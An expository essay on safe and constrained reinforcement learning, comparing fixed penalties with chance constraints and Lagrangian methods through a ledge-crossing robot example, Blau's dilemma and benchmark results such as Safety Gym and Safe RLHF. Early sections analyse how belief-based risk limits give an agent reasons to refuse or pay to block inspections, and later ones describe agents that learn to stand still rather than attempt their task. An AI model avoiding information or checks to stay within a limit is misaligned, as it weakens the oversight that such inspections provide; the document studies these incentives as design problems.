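The same problem arises with the ledge that is cracked one time in ten and, when cracked, has a 0.1 probability of causing a fall per crossing. Suppose the robot may cross only if the probability of a fall, given everything it knows, is at most 0.01. Tossing a coin to decide whether to cross doesn't help, because the robot knows the result before it crosses. Without further information, the probability of a fall is exactly 0.01, so the robot crosses in 5 steps.

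Now someone offers to inspect the ledge free of charge and report whether it is cracked. Nine times in ten the ledge is sound and the robot crosses. One time in ten it is cracked, the probability of a fall rises to 0.1, and the robot has to take the detour. The average trip becomes

$$0.9\times 5+0.1\times 10=5.5$$

steps, so the inspection is worth $-0.5$ steps and the robot should refuse it. A less reliable inspection does less harm. If it finds a crack only half the time and never raises a false alarm, the robot detours on 5% of trips and takes 5.25 steps on average. These are the two parts of Blau's dilemma, that information has negative value and that perfect information has the lowest value of all.

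A finite penalty never has this effect. With $C=1{,}000$ and no inspection, the robot takes the 10-step detour. With the inspection, it crosses when the ledge is sound and detours when it is cracked. This takes 5.5 steps on average, 4.5 fewer than without the inspection.

The general reason is that an agent without constraints can always ignore what it hears. Pozzi, Malings and Minca, in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, also give a geometric proof. Write $b$ for the probability that the ledge is cracked. The expected cost of the better route is

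$$\min\{\,5+0.1\,b\,C,\;\;10\,\}$$

with a penalty. An inspection replaces $b$ with a higher or lower number, but the average of the possible numbers is still $b$. The cost rises with $b$ and then levels off, so good news saves at least as much on average as bad news costs. With the limit, the number of steps is 5 when $b$ is at most 0.1 and jumps to 10 above that. For a robot at 0.1, good news saves nothing and bad news costs five steps.

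A jump also gives great importance to information that is almost worthless. Suppose a poor test only moves $b$ from 0.1 to 0.101 or 0.099, with equal probability. The robot then has to take the detour half the time, which adds 2.5 steps on average, five times as many as the perfect inspection adds. A robot that starts just above the limit would accept up to 2.5 extra steps for a similar test, because the test might bring $b$ back under 0.1.

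Pozzi and colleagues give an example based on building regulations, in which a failure costs the owner of a structure three times as much as a repair. The owner would therefore choose to repair only if the probability of failure exceeded one third, but the regulations require a repair above 0.1. If a fairly noisy inspection is available, an owner whose structure is just below 0.1 would pay up to 14% of the cost of a repair to prevent the inspection, while an owner whose structure is at the limit would pay up to 56% to have it. *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints* (Li and Pozzi, 2021) extends the analysis to maintenance over many years, covering both single inspections and permanent sensors.

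They also narrow the dilemma by distinguishing rules that depend on the true state of the world from rules that depend on what the agent believes. A rule of the first kind, such as "never cross a cracked ledge", can be written as an infinite entry in an ordinary table of costs. Under that rule an uninformed robot must take the detour, and the inspection saves it 4.5 steps. Only rules that depend on the agent's beliefs can give information a negative value.

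### Replies to Blau

One reply is that the calculation leaves out the benefit of the inspection. The inspection reduced the probability of a fall from 0.01 to 0 and added half a step per trip, or 50 steps for each fall prevented. Anyone who considers a fall worse than 50 extra steps should welcome the inspection. The robot's rule doesn't count this benefit, because it puts no penalty on a fall as long as the probability stays within the limit. On this view, $-0.5$ is correct but measures only part of what the designer cares about.

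Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, who had introduced chance-constrained programming in the 1950s, replied in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). They complained that Blau moved from the example to broad claims about Bayesian and classical statistics without developing them. Hogan, Morris and Thompson, in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), compared chance-constrained programming with a method that charges for correcting a shortfall afterwards, a form of penalty. They judged chance constraints "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Charnes and Cooper responded to that paper in 1983.

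The later exchange was about whether some utility function could replace a chance constraint, which would remove the dilemma. R. Jagannathan proposed such a function in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985), and with it the value of information behaved normally. Irving LaValle argued against this possibility in *On the "Bayesability" of chance-constrained programming problems* (1986). In a 1987 *Response* to Jagannathan's paper, LaValle objected that the new problem was not equivalent to the original one, so this result did not refute Blau. Jagannathan's own *Response* gave a counterexample to a result LaValle had relied on. Robert Nau re-examined the dispute in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained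 programming.

The ledge example supports LaValle on the main point. A robot with a penalty of 500 crosses when $b$ is below 0.1 and detours when it is above 0.1, as the limit requires, and is indifferent at 0.1. Someone watching it choose routes could hardly tell it from the robot with the limit. But the robot with the penalty gains 4.5 from the inspection, while the robot with the limit loses 0.5. A utility function can therefore reproduce a robot's choice of route without reproducing its attitude to information.

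Another answer changes only the constraint. It applies the limit to the robot's whole plan, judged before the inspection, rather than to each crossing given what the robot knows at the time. The plan of crossing whatever the inspector reports has an overall risk of 0.01, so it is permitted. Since the robot can always ignore the inspection, free information can't have a negative value. Hill (2013) defends a related conclusion for decision makers who depart from expected utility because they can't put exact probabilities on events. If their preferences concern plans for the contingencies they actually foresee, the value of information is not negative, subject to a condition on what information is offered.

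| Rule | Cost without inspection | Cost with inspection | Value of inspection | Risk of a fall with inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 0.01 on each crossing | 5 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Limit of 0.01 on the whole plan | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

The second row removes the paradox, but the designer may not like how the robot then behaves. When the inspector reports a crack, the robot still walks out on to the ledge, with a 0.1 probability of falling, because the ledge would have been sound on nine trips in ten.

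### Plans that look wrong half way through

The same difficulty appears in constrained MDPs with no uncertainty about the environment. In an ordinary MDP, a policy that is optimal at the start remains optimal in every state it later reaches. This is Bellman's principle, and most planning algorithms depend on it. Moshe Haviv showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) that the only optimal policy of a constrained problem may violate this principle.

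Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, work through Haviv's example. The process starts by moving with equal probability to one of two places. In the first, the agent has no choices and spends 20% of its time in bad states. In the second, it chooses between a cautious option that earns 10 per step and a bolder one that earns 20 per step and spends 10% of the time in bad states. The limit on the expected share of time in bad states is 12.5%. Under the bolder option the overall share is

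$$0.5\times 0.2+0.5\times 0.1=0.15$$

so the agent must choose the cautious one. But an agent that started in the second place, with the same limit, would be free to choose the bolder option, since 10% is within 12.5%. The first agent has to give up half its income because of something that might have happened to it and didn't.

Chong and colleagues show that a form of Bellman's principle still holds if the limit changes along the way. The possibility of landing in the first of the two places takes up most of the original limit, leaving a limit of 5% for the second. Under that limit, the cautious option is optimal in the second place too. The penalty on time in bad states stays the same throughout, so only the limit has to change.

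The adjustment can also go the wrong way. In another of their examples, a person wants to keep the chance of going broke before retirement below 0.3 and has a very small chance of winning a lottery. Without a win, living carefully leaves a 0.2 chance of going broke. If the chance of winning is 1 in 100, even certain ruin after a win brings the total chance to only about 0.21. The optimal plan is therefore to squander the winnings, because a win is too unlikely for ruin after it to break the limit.

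Haviv's remedy is to require the limit to hold in every run instead of on average. A plan that meets this requirement at the start also meets it in every later state, and the agent can no longer squander the winnings. In Haviv's example, though, no policy can satisfy the requirement, because half of all runs end in the place with 20% bad states whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues suggest applying limits only to consequences the agent can control. With a limit of 12.5% on the second place alone, the bolder option is optimal from either starting point.

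A designer who uses a chance constraint has to choose between two faults. If the agent applies its limit afresh whenever it learns something, it may have reason to avoid learning. If it sticks to the limit it started with, it may later do things that look reckless or needlessly timid. An agent with a fixed penalty has neither problem, because the penalty for a fall stays the same whatever the agent learns. This is the best argument that the axioms are more than a matter of taste.

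### Limits without a price

The main argument for constraints is that people may find them easier to specify than penalties. To set a penalty, someone has to decide how many minutes of delay are as bad as one injury, and the people involved may be unable to agree on a figure or unwilling to name one. They may still agree that a robot should fall on no more than one trip in 200.

In terms of the axioms, such a limit can be a deliberately incomplete preference. It defines which policies are acceptable but leaves open how much worse a risk of 0.02 is than one of 0.01. Several parties can each contribute a limit, for instance a city on noise and an insurer on falls, without settling how much noise is worth one fall, as they would have to with a single reward. Skalse and Abate compare their theorem on weightings to one by the economist John Harsanyi, who showed that if a group and its members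 all maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

A regulator may also prefer limits because the right penalty depends on costs it may not know. On the original ledge, a company that loses \$1 for every extra step will send its robots on the detour if a fall costs it more than \$500. A company that loses \$10 a step needs a fine of more than \$5,000. The regulator can apply one limit to both companies without knowing either figure. Pozzi and colleagues show that a regulator that does know the costs can replace the limit with payments that give owners no reason to avoid inspections. In the building example, a fine for failure of about four times the cost of a repair, together with a 30% subsidy for repairs, moves the owner's threshold from one third to the required 0.1. The fines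 and subsidies then balance on average.

Each limit still implies a trade-off between falls and extra steps, even if nobody states it, and the same limit can imply very different trade-offs in different places. Suppose a company has two ledges. Crossing either one carries a 0.01 probability of a fall, and both have a safe detour, which takes 5 extra steps at the first ledge and 50 at the second. With a limit of 0.005 at each site, the robots toss a coin at both to decide whether to cross, which on average adds 27.5 steps and causes 0.01 falls per pair of trips. If they always took the first detour and always crossed the second ledge, they would cause the same number of falls and add only 5 steps. Under the separate limits, avoiding a fall is implicitly worth 500 steps at the first site and 5,000 at the second.

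An economist would call that waste, and would be right if the falls only damaged robots. If the falls injured people, those living below the second ledge might reasonably object to the cheaper plan, since it doubles their risk and removes everyone else's. A single limit on total falls would permit that plan, as would a uniform penalty between 500 and 5,000, but the separate limits rule it out.

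## Finding the right penalty in practice, and what the comparisons show

After choosing a penalty or a limit, a designer still needs an algorithm to find the best policy under it. The theorems assume exact values for every state, but a practical agent estimates them from a limited number of noisy runs, usually with a neural network. The size of the penalty then affects how well the agent learns, even when it doesn't change which policy is best.

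### How a large penalty gets in the way

On the original ledge, with its 0.01 probability of a fall, a single crossing nearly always costs 5 and occasionally costs $5+C$, so its standard deviation is

$$\sigma=C\sqrt{0.01\times 0.99}\approx 0.1\,C$$

With a penalty of 1,000, the ledge's average return is −15, five lower than the detour's. The robot needs about 1,600 crossings before the standard error of its average falls to half that gap. A penalty just above the threshold of 500 requires more crossings because the gap is so small. At 600, the robot needs about 14,000. At a million, it needs about 400, since the gap has grown along with the noise.

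A huge penalty makes it hard for the robot to tell which of two equally risky paths along the ledge is better when one is a step shorter. To estimate the difference to within half a step, the robot must try each path about 79,000 times if the penalty is 1,000, and about 79 billion times if it is a million.

The same noise also affects the robot's value estimates. A value network usually learns by reducing the square of its prediction errors. If it predicts a cost of 15 for the ledge and the robot falls, with a penalty of 1,000, the squared error is about 980,000, whereas a prediction that is wrong by one step adds 1. The network is therefore trained mostly to fit the falls. Constrained methods such as CSPO avoid this by training a second network to predict the safety cost. A designer with a fixed penalty could also train two networks and add their predictions, so the benefit comes more from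 separating the predictions than from using a constraint.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, produced the problem on purpose by training a video-game character under an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground. The Lagrange multiplier, which rose for as long as the character broke the constraint, grew without limit. The value network's errors exploded, and performance collapsed. After 7.5 million steps they switched to a feasible constraint, but performance did not recover in the remaining 2.5 million. Learning stayed stable when they rescaled the task and constraint weights to add up to 1.

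A large penalty can also teach an agent to do nothing. Suppose a robot that can barely walk takes 20 steps and falls on one trip in five, whichever route it chooses. It loses $20+0.2\,C$ points on average if it moves, where $C$ is the penalty for a fall, and 100 points if it stands still until the episode ends. If the penalty is above 400, it does better to stand still, so it gets no practice at walking. But once it can walk, it needs a penalty above 500 to prefer the detour. No fixed penalty suits both stages, but one that starts low and rises would, whether an algorithm adjusts it or the designer sets a schedule in advance.

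In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) warn of this kind of early over-caution and attribute it partly to costs that arrive only at the moment of violation. Their remedy adds a small cost for each move towards a violation and cancels it when the agent backs away. In the Safety Gym environments they highlight, this raised the return for a given level of cost only when the penalty was small. Giving the agent an extra input that showed how close it was to breaking the rule helped at every penalty they tried.

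### How a small penalty goes unnoticed

With a penalty of 400, the robot learns to take the ledge, at an average cost of 9. Its learning curve looks healthy because the algorithm has solved the problem it was given. The robot falls on average once in 100 trips, so a test of 100 trips has a 37% chance of showing no falls. A penalty that is too high is easier to spot because the robot stands still.

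A risk budget at least gives the designer a number to compare the failure rate with. But telling a failure rate of 0.01 from a budget of 0.005 takes about 1,600 trips by the same standard as before, and an algorithm that adjusts its own penalty has to work with the same counts.

### Four ways to set the penalty

The simplest method is to try several penalties, with a full training run for each. The designer measures the task reward and safety cost of each finished policy, then keeps the one with the highest reward among those within the safety budget.

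PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the penalty during a single run. It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy, as TRPO does but with simpler calculations. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes and records rewards and safety costs.
2. For each action, it estimates how much more reward, $A_R$, and how much more safety cost, $A_C$, the action brought than the policy's average choice in that state.
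3. It makes actions with a high $A_R-\lambda A_C$ more likely.
4. It raises the multiplier $\lambda$ if the average cost exceeded the budget, and otherwise lowers it.

This doesn't remove the need for tuning, because the designer still has to choose a starting value and a learning rate for the multiplier. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a widely used software library, warns that large values of either can lead to low reward and small values to violations. The multiplier also reacts late, because it reflects the sum of past violations. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) addresses this with a technique from control engineering that makes the multiplier also respond to the size of the current violation and to how quickly the cost is rising. This damps the oscillations but adds two more settings.

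Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) treats each update as a small constrained problem of its own. Given the current policy $\pi_k$, it looks for a nearby policy $\pi$ with the highest estimated reward, subject to

$$J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[A_C\big]\le d$$

where $J_C$ is the expected safety cost. The left side predicts the cost of the new policy from data collected with the old one. CPO solves an approximate version of this problem analytically, which gives it a fresh penalty weight at every update and avoids the wait for a multiplier to catch up. But if the prediction is wrong, the new policy can break the limit.

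The CSPO method, from 2026, keeps the multiplier and adds a temporary correction. Let $g$ be the amount by which the policy exceeds its budget, and $\nabla g$ the gradient of that excess, which measures how strongly it responds to changes in the network's weights. While $g$ is positive, the effective multiplier is

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2}$$

and when the policy is within budget the extra term is zero. The correction aims to remove a fraction $\alpha$ of the excess. For example, suppose an agent with a budget of 25 has a cost of 35, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. If the gradient has length 1, the correction adds 3 to the multiplier. If it has length 5, so that a small change in the weights changes the cost a lot, the correction adds only 0.12. A uniform penalty would push too weakly in the first case or overshoot in the second.

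The extra term is the gradient of a squared penalty. A squared penalty of any finite size would leave a small violation on its own, but here the ordinary multiplier removes it. *CSPO* proves that the correction does not change the solutions of the constrained problem (strictly, the points that satisfy its first-order conditions). It also acknowledges that the method depends on accurate cost gradients, which may be noisy when violations are rare.

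### What Safety Gym compared

Ray and colleagues published the best-known early comparison in 2019, alongside Safety Gym. Three simulated robots (a simple point, a car and a four-legged walker) each had three tasks at two obstacle densities, making 18 environments. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps and had a cost budget of 25, and each step with an unsafe contact added 1 to the cost. The point and the car trained for 10 million steps and the walker for 100 million, with three random seeds per environment.

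The table gives averages over all 18 environments as a fraction of the result for plain PPO. "Excess cost" is the amount over budget at the end of training, and "cost during training" is the average per step over the whole run.

| Method | Reward | Excess cost | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
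| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The two Lagrangian methods nearly eliminated the excess cost but lost at least two thirds of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward but far exceeded the cost limit, which Ray and colleagues attribute to errors in its approximations. Because they rank any agent that breaks the limit below any that keeps it, they consider the Lagrangian methods clearly better. PPO-Lagrangian earned essentially no reward with the walker, although plain PPO learned to walk. Learning the multiplier therefore doesn't reliably prevent an agent from giving up on its task.

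The experiment doesn't show whether a fixed penalty would have done as well. The plain versions of PPO and TRPO received no information about safety costs, so their penalty was zero, and both "penalty" methods adjusted theirs throughout training. Later papers sometimes draw a broader lesson. *CSPO*, for instance, cites the study as evidence that simple methods work well, and says this motivated both Lagrangian methods and methods that add a cost penalty to the reward. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand and caution that the results may not show any of them at its best.

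### Later benchmarks disagree about the ranking

*CSPO* reports a larger comparison, against 11 other methods on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. Each task had a cost budget of 25, and each method ran with five seeds. The next table gives the reward on four of the tasks, with the cost in brackets.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID multiplier | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal (navigation) | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 23.8 (23.7) |
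| CarGoal (navigation) | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) | 27.1 (24.0) |
| HalfCheetah (speed limit) | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) | 2,008 (15.5) |
| Hopper (speed limit) | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) | 1,692 (7.1) |

CSPO kept within budget on all nine tasks and usually earned the most reward among the methods that did. On HalfCheetah, however, at least four rivals earned more without exceeding the budget. The closest rival in design is APPO, which combines a multiplier with a squared penalty but does not scale it by the gradient. On PointGoal, APPO earned 23.1 and CSPO earned 23.8, with overlapping confidence intervals. The scaling seems to help, but not by much on that task. The fraction $\alpha$ needed tuning, to 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for tasks with a speed limit.

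The ranking of methods can depend heavily on the tasks. Stooke and colleagues' multiplier earned more reward than the ordinary multiplier on all five speed-limit tasks, though sometimes only very slightly more, and far less on all four navigation tasks.

Rankings also depend on how strict the limit is. *SB-TRPO* (2025) compared methods under hard constraints, measuring the probability of safety and the reward earned safely (safe reward). CPO, which went far over budget in Safety Gym, was the safest of the three older methods on most tasks. In the PointGoal task, its probability of safety was 0.86, against 0.79 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.47 for PPO-Lagrangian. But its safe reward was −1.3, compared with 1.3 for PPO-Lagrangian. The new SB-TRPO method had a probability of safety of 0.68 and the highest safe reward, 1.6. None of these results shows that one algorithm is safest in general.

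### When fixed penalties get a proper search

Most of these benchmarks leave out an obvious baseline, a carefully tuned fixed penalty. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) included one in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. On each of eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, they trained PPO agents with 25 fixed multipliers, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10, with ten seeds for each. They plotted reward against cost to estimate the best available trade-off. Then, for two cost budgets per task, they compared the fixed multiplier that matched the budget with an ordinary learned multiplier and a PID-controlled one.

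The better update rule varied between tasks, and between budgets within one task, because the slope of the trade-off curve changed. Where the curve is steep, a slightly tighter budget reduces the reward a lot, but where it is flat, almost any multiplier in the region gives a similar reward. An experiment with a single budget, such as the usual 25, can therefore make one method look better only because of the budget chosen.

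The best fixed multiplier varied a great deal between tasks, and finding it took a lot of computation. The study used 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each, about 57,000 hours of processor time, and 2,000 of those runs went to the sweep of fixed multipliers. A designer who has already chosen a budget would rather do one run than 25. But the sweep also shows how performance would change under a looser or tighter budget, which may help a designer who has not yet chosen one.

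Finding the right penalties gets much harder when there are several rules. Roy and colleagues gave their game character a goal to reach and up to three rules: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven penalties for each rule, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, in every combination. With the marker rule alone, the character obeyed the rule at every penalty and also performed well at many of them. Only 2 of the 49 combinations produced a character that obeyed the rules and did well at its task when the lava rule was added, and none of the 343 combinations did with all three rules.

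Roy and colleagues suggest that designers specify how often each behavior should occur and let Lagrange multipliers set the penalty weights. This worked when they imposed rules one at a time. With five at once, the character obeyed them all by settling into a trivial routine and never learned to reach the goal. They then added a constraint that the character reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and let that constraint's multiplier increase the weight on the main reward. With this change, the character reached its goal and obeyed all five rules.

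The comparison is a little unfair to fixed penalties, because those agents trained for 3 million steps without the added constraint on success, whereas the agents with five rules trained for 10 million. Even in a fairer test, the number of runs in a grid search would grow from 7 to 49 to 343. A more efficient search would need fewer runs but would still have to set the weights jointly.

A penalty that suits one task may not suit the next, so some methods keep adjusting it after training. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose network weights are frozen after training, so they adapt to a new task only through the record of what has happened so far. Its method, A-Lag, predicts the immediate cost of each action and multiplies the action's probability by $e^{-\lambda \hat c}$, where $\hat c$ is the predicted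 cost.

A-Lag starts $\lambda$ at zero and updates it after each episode. On all five tasks it had a lower average cost than the same kind of agent without a multiplier, and on four it had a lower final reward. It still needs an upper limit on $\lambda$ for each task, which Kwon and colleagues set in advance from the training tasks.

*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) also found that a learned multiplier led to fewer and smaller violations than either a small or a larger fixed one. Some still larger fixed penalty should normally reduce violations further, so this result mainly shows that the fixed values it tried were poor choices.

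### The case against fixed penalties

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that deep learning should use constraints for any non-negotiable requirement. Their argument extends beyond reinforcement learning to fairness limits and memory budgets, and they give three reasons for it.

One problem is that the right penalty may not exist. An example is minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The solution is $x=\arcsin\epsilon$, but the penalised objective $\cos x+c\sin x$ is always lowest at an end of the interval. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, which breaks the limit, and if $c$ is above 1, it is at 0, which is needlessly cautious.

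This argument changes somewhat when policies may randomise. With a limit of 0.5, the constrained answer has a cost of 0.87. Tossing a coin to choose between the two ends also gives an average $\sin x$ of 0.5, but its average cost is only 0.5. If the limit applies to the average, as it does in a CMDP, the coin toss is better, and it is one of the policies that tie at $c=1$. In reinforcement learning, the difficulty is then that a fixed penalty cannot break the tie, as in the ledge example. The original argument still applies in full to a system that must be deterministic.

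Another reason is that penalties are hard to tune. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. They tried 20 penalties across six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest gave 54% or less, and the rest gave 75% or more. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a learned multiplier, and 15 reached the target. The classifier trained with the multiplier was 84% accurate at the target, compared with 74% for the one trained with the closest penalty.

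A penalty and a step size are different quantities, so testing both on the same grid is somewhat arbitrary. Ramirez and colleagues concede in a footnote that a finer search might well find a suitable penalty between 1 and 2.15. In another example, where a network had to lose half its connections, a bisection search needed seven training runs to find a suitable penalty. A constrained method can do this in one run. In their timings, a multiplier lengthened a run by about 5% in the classification task and under 2% in the other.

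Their last reason is accountability. A limit is a claim about the finished system that outsiders can check, and anyone who relaxes it has to change a stated number. Lowering a penalty also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning. This holds whatever the algorithm, though it would be easy to overlook in my small ledge examples, where everyone can see the probabilities.

Accountability still depends on someone reporting the level and testing it, and a designer who uses a fixed penalty can also publish a target failure rate.

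Ramirez and colleagues also answer five objections:

- **A penalty may describe the problem better.** They agree when the quantity is a preference with no natural threshold, and exclude such cases from their argument.
- **Fixed penalties are practical.** They fit ordinary training software and need no extra variables. The reply is that a learned multiplier fits nearly as well.
- **Fixed penalties are often good enough.** Moderate tuning may give an acceptable trade-off, but the reply is that an acceptable trade-off may still fall short of the requirement.
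- **Constrained problems can be hard to solve.** Multipliers may oscillate or diverge. On the cosine example the plain update does not converge at all, and only a damped version finds the answer. Ramirez and colleagues see this as a reason to improve the methods.
- **A constraint met in training may fail on new data.** They accept this and reply that penalties have the same weakness.

Ramirez and colleagues observe that the right penalty is often a single value, while many step sizes work. This argument is weakest for the strictest requirement, a risk budget of zero. If failure is avoidable, every penalty above the threshold then gives the right optimal policy, so the designer can choose from a wide range, limited at the top by the learning problems described earlier. The argument is much stronger for a budget such as 0.005.

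### A fixed charge on the excess

In one case, involving language models, researchers moved from a learned multiplier back to a fixed weight. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, fitted to people's judgements, scores the answers. *Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai and colleagues, is an early example of using safety thresholds in RLHF, and Ramirez and colleagues cite it as a large-scale use of the Lagrangian approach.

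*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also scores reward and safety cost separately, but it replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed weight on the excess cost. It maximises

$$J_R-\lambda\,\max\{J_C,\,0\}$$

where $J_R$ is the expected reward and $J_C$ is the expected safety cost minus the permitted level. The penalty disappears once the model is within its limit.

This differs from charging for each failure, and on the ledge the difference is decisive. With a budget of 0.005, a robot that crosses on a fraction $\theta$ of its trips has a total cost of

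$$10-5\,\theta+\lambda\,\max\{0.01\,\theta-0.005,\;0\}$$

Up to $\theta=0.5$, more crossing only saves steps. Beyond that, each further crossing saves 5 steps and adds $0.01\,\lambda$. So any $\lambda$ above 500 makes the coin toss the single best policy, which no fixed penalty per fall could do. But this penalty depends on how often the robot falls across all its trips, so the algorithm has to estimate that rate, as it would with a learned multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties on the violation itself from their criticism.

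*Certifiable Safe RLHF* bounds the remaining violation in a similar way to the value-at-risk argument. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, a policy can gain at most $R_{\max}$ by breaking the limit, so the best penalised policy exceeds it by at most $R_{\max}/\lambda$. Setting $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$ therefore keeps the excess within $\epsilon$. For a maximum reward of 10 and a tolerance of 0.01, a weight of 1,000 is enough. The experiments use a fixed, moderate weight, so the guarantee for small tolerances does not carry over to them. The limit applies to the average over answers because, according to the paper, a limit on every single answer is too brittle to optimise. A model can therefore satisfy the average limit and still give some harmful answers.

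P3O, one of the methods compared with *CSPO* on robot benchmarks, uses the same idea and applies a penalty proportional to the excess cost. On Hopper it earned a reward of 1,255 within the budget, about twice as much as PPO-Lagrangian, whose results varied widely between runs. Large coefficients make the method sensitive to noise here, as they do elsewhere. In the ledge example with a weight of 100,000, a robot just under its budget has an incentive of 5 to cross more, while one just over it has an incentive of 995 to cross less. A small error in the estimated failure rate is enough to switch between the two.

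## Learning a penalty by incurring it, and planning under uncertainty

Most comparisons of penalties and constraints evaluate the finished policy and treat failures during training as data. On the original ledge, with a penalty of 1,000, a robot needed about 1,600 crossings, including about 16 falls, to establish that the detour is better. Outside a simulator, the designer has to pay for the damage from those falls.

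### The first failure

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, point out that an agent with no prior knowledge and no model of its environment learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it or something similar.

The argument is exact for a learner that keeps a separate estimate for each state and can't generalise between them. Imagine two environments that differ only in that entering a certain state incurs a penalty $C$ in one and no penalty in the other. Until the learner first enters that state, it receives the same observations and penalties in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. If it would eventually enter the state when there is no penalty, it will also do so when there is one. A learner that tries everything therefore enters every unsafe state within its reach at least once, provided it gets a fresh start after each failure.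 With 100 such states, that means at least 100 failures, whether $C$ is ten or ten million, because the penalty for a state can affect the learner's behaviour only after it has entered that state once.

Many standard methods do try everything. The usual proof that Q-learning finds the best policy assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. (Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state from experience.)

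The failures don't have to continue forever. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) studies a learner that chooses repeatedly among several machines, some of them unsafe. The learner discards a machine as soon as the evidence against it is strong enough. On average, it discards every unsafe machine within a finite number of rounds, and after that it makes no more unsafe choices. It may also discard some safe machines, and there is a trade-off between deciding quickly and keeping the safe ones. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) extends the approach to MDPs, where it may take some time to find out that an action was unsafe.

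### Optimism about the unknown

Efficient learners often seek out whatever they know least about. The 2003 algorithm R-MAX, for example, counts the visits to each state and plans as if every state with too few visits gave the highest possible reward, according to *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014). The agent goes to these states and either finds the reward or learns that it isn't there, so it never overlooks a good option because of unlucky early results. Most of the exploration methods the paper discusses are similarly optimistic.

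An agent that is optimistic about unfamiliar states is drawn to a pit it has not visited. If it treats a state as known only after five visits, it may fall in five times. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because the agent ignores the penalty until the state is known.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), by Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel, shows the effect in a small grid world where some moves are irreversible. An adapted R-MAX agent headed greedily for unseen squares. Its second move happened to be safe, but its third left it stuck. A more careful explorer looked at more of the map first and then made a move it had earlier classed as unsafe.

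### Dangers that agents forget

An agent that has failed once may fail again in the same way. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) named this problem after Sisyphus, who had to push the same boulder uphill for ever. They studied deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate action values with a neural network and usually learn from a buffer of recent experience.

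Once a DQN has learned to avoid a danger, it stops collecting examples of it, and the old examples eventually drop out of the replay buffer. Training on other states continues to change the network's weights, and nothing keeps the values of the dangerous states low. The agent then returns to those states, fails and learns to avoid them again. Storing all past experience only delays this, because the failures become an ever smaller share of the data. An agent with a separate table entry for each state doesn't forget in this way.

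Lipton and colleagues built a very simple game, Adventure Seeker, to demonstrate the problem. A player on a hill moves left or right and earns more the higher it stands, but it dies if it goes over the edge at the top. The best policy is to climb to a certain height and turn back. A DQN learned this quickly, but with further training it ended up always moving uphill. On Cart-Pole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the DQN eventually failed at a constant rate.

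As described, failure in both games ended the episode but carried no separate penalty. Saunders and colleagues tested an explicit penalty in Atari games. In Pong, they counted it as a catastrophe when the paddle went near the bottom of the screen, and set the penalty well above the most the agent could earn in an episode. The agent learned to avoid that area most of the time, but its catastrophe rate levelled off above zero.

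To find out why, they gave an agent the penalty but blocked it from carrying out the forbidden moves, and counted how often it attempted them. The table gives the long-run number of attempts per episode.

| How the agent picks actions | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, using the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

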